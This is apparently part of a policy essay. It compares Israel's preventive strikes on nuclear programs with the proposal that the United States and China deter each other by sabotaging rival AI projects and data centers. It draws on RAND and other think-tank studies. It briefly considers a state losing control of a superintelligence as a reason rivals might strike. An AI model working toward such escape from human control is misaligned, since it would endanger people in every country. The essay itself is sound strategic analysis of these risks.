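| Episode | Service chiefs' view | American position | Time to next Israeli election | Public support beforehand | Expected retaliation | Outcome |
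|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Chief of staff for; heads of Mossad and Military Intelligence against | Had warned against hasty action; not told of the raid | 3 weeks | No poll; secret | Limited, with Iraq at war with Iran | Strike; no retaliation |
| Pakistan, 1982–87 | – | – | – | No poll; secret | War between India and Pakistan | No strike; Pakistan built a bomb |
| Syria, 2007 | For | Preferred diplomacy; promised not to obstruct | 17 months | No poll; secret | War possible but unlikely | Strike; no retaliation |
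| Iran, 2010–12 | Against | Against | From two years to a few months | 19–31% for Israel alone in most 2012 polls | War with Iran and Hezbollah | No strike |
| Iran, June 2025 | For | Preferred talks but shared intelligence; later joined | 16 months | 45% without American backing | Heavy missile fire from Iran | Twelve-day war |
| Iran, February 2026 | For | Joint attack | 8 months | 44–49% for joining the Americans | Heavy missile fire from Iran | War lasting weeks; sporadic fire since |
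| Iran, autumn 2026 | Chief of staff against the timing; head of Mossad reportedly planned an operation | Withheld approval | Weeks before, then after | 42% in July | Renewed war | No strike as of 7 December |

The chief of staff's view matches the outcomes best. Each chief of staff favored the strikes Israel carried out during his tenure, and in both periods when Israel held back from attacking Iran, the chief of staff opposed the plan or its timing. Differences in how aggressive the generals were don't fully explain this pattern, because the same general could take different positions at different times. Gabi Ashkenazi supported bombing Syria's reactor but opposed attacking Iran three years later. Eyal Zamir commanded both wars with Iran and then resisted a third attack before the election. The other service chiefs seem to matter less, since Begin went ahead without the support of two of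 them.

Israel's decisions on Iran fit the American position equally well. Israel attacked when it had, or expected, American help, and held back when Washington refused. *Restraining an Ally* cites the political scientist Jeremy Pressman's finding that strong allies usually succeed in restraining weaker ones when they put their resources into it. Henry Kissinger thought that going to war against known American wishes would be "a monumental decision" for Israel. But Israel bombed the reactors in Iraq and Syria without American approval, probably because it did not need American help.

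It is impossible to say whether the generals or the Americans mattered more in decisions about Iran, because they were on the same side each time. The generals' advice also depended partly on Washington. According to the BESA Center, one argument against an attack around 2010 was that Obama might not help defend Israel from Iran's response.

A history of fighting, the strongest factor in Fuhrmann and Kreps's study, fits Israel's record fairly well. Israel struck Iraq and Syria after fighting wars with both, but did not strike Pakistan, with which it had fought no war. It also left Algeria's nuclear plants alone, which Fuhrmann attributes partly to the absence of a major war between the two countries. Iran and Israel had not openly attacked each other's territory in 2012, when Israel did not strike, but had done so by 2025, when it did. However, Iran's air defenses and Hezbollah collapsed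 during the same exchange of attacks, so it is unclear whether hostility or opportunity led Israel to strike.

Expected retaliation only partly explains when Israel attacked. It was low for the two reactors and high in 2012, when Israel did not attack, but Netanyahu attacked in 2025 and 2026 knowing that Iran would fire missiles at Israeli cities. By then he expected Israel to withstand them. How soon an election is due does not predict an attack. Israel struck three weeks before a vote in 1981 and well over a year before one in 2007 and 2025, and held back in the last weeks of the 2026 campaign. Public support was lowest in 2012, but it was only slightly higher before the 2026 war than the following summer, when Israel did not attack.

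### The limits of the Israeli evidence

Seven episodes are too few to tell this many explanations apart, and they are not independent. Netanyahu was prime minister in four of them and drew on the Iraqi and Syrian cases in arguing for an attack on Iran. The damage done in June 2025 made it easier to attack again eight months later. The list also leaves out any plan that a prime minister privately considered and dropped.

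Schweller's threshold of 1,000 battle deaths produces odd results. Iran's own figures imply fewer than 800 military deaths in June 2025, so the twelve-day war would not count, even with Israel's dead included, but the 2026 war very likely would. Levy more usefully treats prevention as a motive or strategy that can lead to anything from a limited strike to a full war. This is closer to the choice ministers face, since they have to approve an attack before they know how many people will die. The 2007 raid, for example, could have become a war if Assad had retaliated.

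Israel may also be too unusual a case to support conclusions about other democracies. It relies on reservists, and Jewish Virtual Library's *Israeli Military Strategy* explains that a long mobilization is very expensive for a small economy, which encourages Israel to strike first. Its citizens have lived with the threat of war since the state was founded. India, another democracy with a hostile neighbor, planned an attack several times but never carried it out.

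But constant danger can't be the whole explanation, because the United States attacked Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2026 without facing a threat comparable to Israel's. Iraq and Iran were both far weaker than the United States, so Schweller could still argue that democracies avoid preventive war against an equal. The Sinai campaign comes closest to contradicting him, though Israel had Britain and France on its side.

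## How far the Israeli pattern carries to AI programs

In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed that the United States and China restrain each other by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They expect that the first state to get AI far more capable than any person could dominate the others. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance, its rivals would secretly spoil the training of its AI systems or physically damage the data centers that train and run them.

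A state that built superintelligence could endanger others by controlling it or by losing control of it. The risk of losing control would give rivals a reason to stop even a government they trusted. The nuclear cases have no equivalent of that risk, since nobody in Begin's cabinet feared that an Iraqi bomb would act on its own.

MAIM is partly a prediction, which *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, breaks into three claims: China will expect to lose almost all its power if only the United States has superintelligence; China will therefore resort to sabotage; and the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Israel's record supports the claim that a threatened government will attack, but gives less reason to think the target will back down. The Begin Doctrine was a public threat much like MAIM, and Israel carried it out. Syria still began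 a secret reactor about 20 years later, and Iran went on enriching uranium through years of threats and sabotage. Both tried to hide or protect their programs rather than give them up. The doctrine may have deterred other governments from ever starting, but such cases would be hard to detect.

### The critics and their alternatives

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an early critique for the research organization RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that a country could not hit hundreds of AI sites in a rival's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also argued that intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. In their view, a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could then stop them from striking. They feared a "hair-trigger balance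 of AI terror". Mazarr later restated their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and that they hide, disperse and duplicate important facilities to make an attack less worthwhile. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient, however the technology develops.

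Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." Theorists use this commitment problem to explain preventive war. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) agree that the problem would be severe, because a country's behavior today is weak evidence of what it would do with overwhelming power, and its leaders may change. But they add that a rival unsure whether superintelligence would bring dominance might need only modest reassurance to decide against war.

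*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study of three scenarios, concludes that the probability of war is low. It finds an attack more likely when a country wants to preserve its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental tasks, than when it wants to prevent someone else's.

That finding fits Israel well, since it has bombed weaker states to protect its own nuclear monopoly in the Middle East. The closest AI equivalent would be a country that already had AGI attacking a rival about to catch up. MAIM depends mainly on the trailing country attacking the leader, and the Israeli strikes provide no evidence of whether a trailing country would do so.

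### Finding the target

A strike was easier for Israeli leaders to choose when the air force could find the target, a technical threshold set a deadline for attacking, the expected delay to the nuclear program seemed worthwhile, and Israel could bear the retaliation. The choice was also easier when the United States helped or at least tolerated the attack, and when enough of Israel's leaders agreed about the threat. Few strikes met all six conditions.

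AI programs meet the first condition better than Syria's reactor did. Israeli intelligence overlooked the reactor for about six years, but a large data center is hard to hide and easy to damage. On 1 March 2026, the day after Israel and the United States attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf. Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates and that another had damaged a third in Bahrain by landing nearby (Fortune 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes disabled two of the three groups of data centers in Amazon's Emirati region. It cites the Uptime Institute, which called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

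Iran was already under attack when it targeted Amazon's data center in Bahrain. Its state media said it had targeted the site for supporting the American military, according to Torre News' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building a future AI system. A preventive strike would mean starting a fight over a system that did not yet exist, and a government at peace has much more to lose from that than Iran had on the second day of a war.

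Destroying a data center would also leave much of an AI program intact. A company can copy its model weights, the numbers a system learns in training, to another building or country. Its engineers know the methods used to produce them, and its documents record them. Israel faced a similar problem in Iran, whose engineers knew how to build more centrifuges. In June 2025 it killed scientists as well as bombing plants, but killing AI engineers would not erase copies of the weights.

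But files are of limited use without computers. Running many copies of an advanced system, or training its successor, takes large numbers of specialized chips, and a large share of the most advanced ones come from Taiwan. Iran made its own centrifuges, so a country that could neither make nor buy replacement chips might recover more slowly than Iran if an attacker could destroy enough of its chips.

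### A deadline nobody can date

Begin and Olmert could each tell their ministers that an attack would become too dangerous once the reactor was running. AI has no agreed equivalent of that deadline. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive in some fields well before others. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a think-tank report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither a distinct nor an observable event.

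The nearest equivalent to a reactor starting up may be an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help build better ones at an ever faster rate. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think a state would be especially likely to risk war if it could see a rival's AI going through one. But acceleration is a matter of degree, and governments could argue for months over whether it had gone far enough to justify an attack.

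They might also lack evidence to argue about. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. A foreign intelligence service might have to steal a company's internal records, as Mossad stole the photographs that identified Syria's building as a reactor. Even those records might show how fast the company was moving but not when it would be too late to attack.

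AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang underestimate how hard it is to observe rivals' AI programs, although their proposal calls for more transparency about data centers. Inspections could help, but Israel bombed Iraq's reactor even though inspectors had access to it, because Begin did not trust them to stop Iraq in time.

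The best argument for the analogy is that an attack could come too late, even if nobody knew when the deadline was. If superintelligence could protect itself or its owner, a leader who waited for proof might lose the chance to act. Begin similarly argued that Israel had to strike Iraq's reactor before it was fueled, and this led ministers to approve the attack on thin evidence. But Israel's debate over Iran between 2009 and 2012 may be a better guide, because the supposed deadline kept moving, Netanyahu never forced a vote, and the threat of an attack was mostly a bargaining tool.

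### What a delay would buy

Delaying a rival's program could be worth more in AI than it was to Israel. Israel already had nuclear weapons, so slowing Iraq or Iran helped only if something else ended the program in the meantime. A country behind in an AI race could use the time to overtake its rival.

Suppose a country is 12 months behind its rival, and it attacks the rival's data centers and sets the rival back 18 months. The attacker is now six months ahead. But if the rival retaliates in kind, the attacker also loses 18 months and is again 12 months behind. Supporters of MAIM might accept this outcome, since both countries would have slowed down and gained time to make their systems safer. A government that attacked to win would have gained nothing, and a third country might have caught up with both.

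An attack would also encourage the target to hide what it rebuilt, as Iraq did after 1981. Even without an attack, governments that followed Mazarr's advice to disperse and conceal their AI facilities would make them harder to strike and monitor. This could make a first strike less tempting, but it could also leave each side less sure of the other's progress.

### Rivals with nuclear weapons

Many of the critics' objections to MAIM also applied to Iran in June 2025. Iran had spread its program over many sites, no single event marked the point of no return, American and Israeli officials disagreed about how urgent the danger was, and nobody could promise that an attack would delay the program permanently. Israel attacked anyway, which suggests that uncertainty alone will not stop a determined government. The attack is therefore the strongest evidence for taking the comparison seriously.

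The United States and China could each answer a strike on their AI programs with nuclear weapons, which Iran could not do. Iraq and Syria did not retaliate for Israel's strikes, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel in June 2025. Fuhrmann and Kreps's study of attacks on nuclear programs offers little guidance on a strike against a nuclear power, because it covers only targets without nuclear weapons. Fear of a wider war helped keep the United States from bombing China's nuclear plants even before China had a bomb.

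Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. They add that leaders might still risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to explain why fear of disaster might restrain governments less in an AI race than in a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a first strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize worth V. If it fails, the attacker suffers damage D, and it pays a cost I either way. Attacking is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

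$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

With even odds and a cost of 10, the prize must be worth more than 120 if failure would mean a loss of 100, and more than 1,020 if failure would mean a loss of 1,000. The case for waiting gets stronger as the possible nuclear war gets worse, because waiting avoids the war. In the AI race, the size of the disaster doesn't affect the calculation, because a government that holds back doesn't prevent the disaster. Its rival may build the dangerous system instead.

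The model gives good reason to doubt that fear of runaway AI alone will slow the race. It gives weaker grounds for predicting that deterrence must fail, because it assumes the winner will dominate completely and the loser cannot retaliate. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every measure a state might take to protect its nuclear weapons. MAIM is also meant to restore deterrence by threatening retaliation before the system is finished.

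Sabotage might avoid the nuclear danger, but an attack that the victim can ignore may be too mild to stop its program. Stokes suggests that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*), and Iran's muted response to the Stuxnet computer worm supports him. But Stuxnet did not stop Iran's uranium stock from growing. A government whose sabotage failed to stop a rival's AI program would have to choose between giving up and escalating.

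The Israeli pattern therefore applies best to a powerful country attacking the AI program of a weaker country that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector. It applies least well to the United States and China, the two countries at the center of the MAIM debate.

### No outside veto

Neither the United States nor China depends on a stronger ally the way Israel depended on Washington when it considered attacking Iran. American or Chinese leaders considering a strike on an AI program would therefore lack both one of the most effective restraints on Israeli leaders and the protection that made war with Iran bearable for them.

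Direct talks between the rivals might partly replace that restraint. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. A channel could let one government ask about an alarming development before acting on it. But a government can dismiss an adversary's assurances more easily than a refusal from a country whose air defenses it needs.

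### Whether leaders believe in the threat

Israeli leaders argued about when and how to stop an enemy's bomb, but they all knew what a nuclear weapon could do. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely. Import AI, a newsletter that discusses the RAND study, says the AI race will make war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". It adds that experts who persuade governments to take AI seriously may also make an attack more likely.

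So far neither government seems to think this way. Mazarr writes that American officials assume they are ahead, and that most reports on official Chinese views describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim of China's AI community, "at least not yet".

Beliefs could change quickly, though. In 1981 news of a single fuel shipment helped persuade Yigael Yadin, who had opposed the raid, to support it. The new belief could also be wrong. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private AI laboratory, as part of American state power. Such researchers could take a company's boast about its next model as evidence of a government plan.

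### Who would say no

In every Israeli debate over a strike for which the chief of staff's view is on record, the outcome has matched that view. An American president considering an attack on Chinese data centers would also have generals to say whether the plan could work and what might follow, but it is less clear who could say that the danger was still years away. Much of the expertise needed to judge a rival's AI is in American companies that compete with that rival and might benefit from its destruction. Meir Dagan could oppose a strike on Iran with authority because he had spent eight years running operations against its nuclear program, and few officials have comparable knowledge of AI.

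RAND's exercises suggest that a sense of urgency could weaken normal deliberation. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government after a hypothetical AGI breakthrough. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would have a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The participants were only playing a game, but their reasoning resembles the argument that ministers in Jerusalem could not wait any longer.

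Sabotage could happen without any public debate, since it needs fewer people and less explanation than an air strike. A president might approve an attack on a training run as an intelligence operation, and Congress might not debate the risk of war until China had retaliated. Stokes recommends that American officials rehearse a decision to block a Chinese AGI program, including when and how they would act. A rehearsal could at least show them who would have to approve an attack and who could object.

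Threats can also commit a country before its voters have considered them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) urges the United States to prepare a detailed, largely secret policy for responding to theft or sabotage of its AI systems, and a short, deliberately vague public statement. The responses it mentions, such as sanctions, are much milder than bombing. But Begin's public promise in 1981 was also short and vague, and it made inaction harder for later prime ministers to explain.

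Public fear of AI would not necessarily become support for a strike. In 2012 most Israelis saw an Iranian bomb as an existential threat, but far fewer wanted Israel to attack alone, even though the bomb would have belonged to an enemy. People may fear AI no matter who builds it. An American who fears American AI companies as much as Chinese ones might want Washington to stop the American program first.
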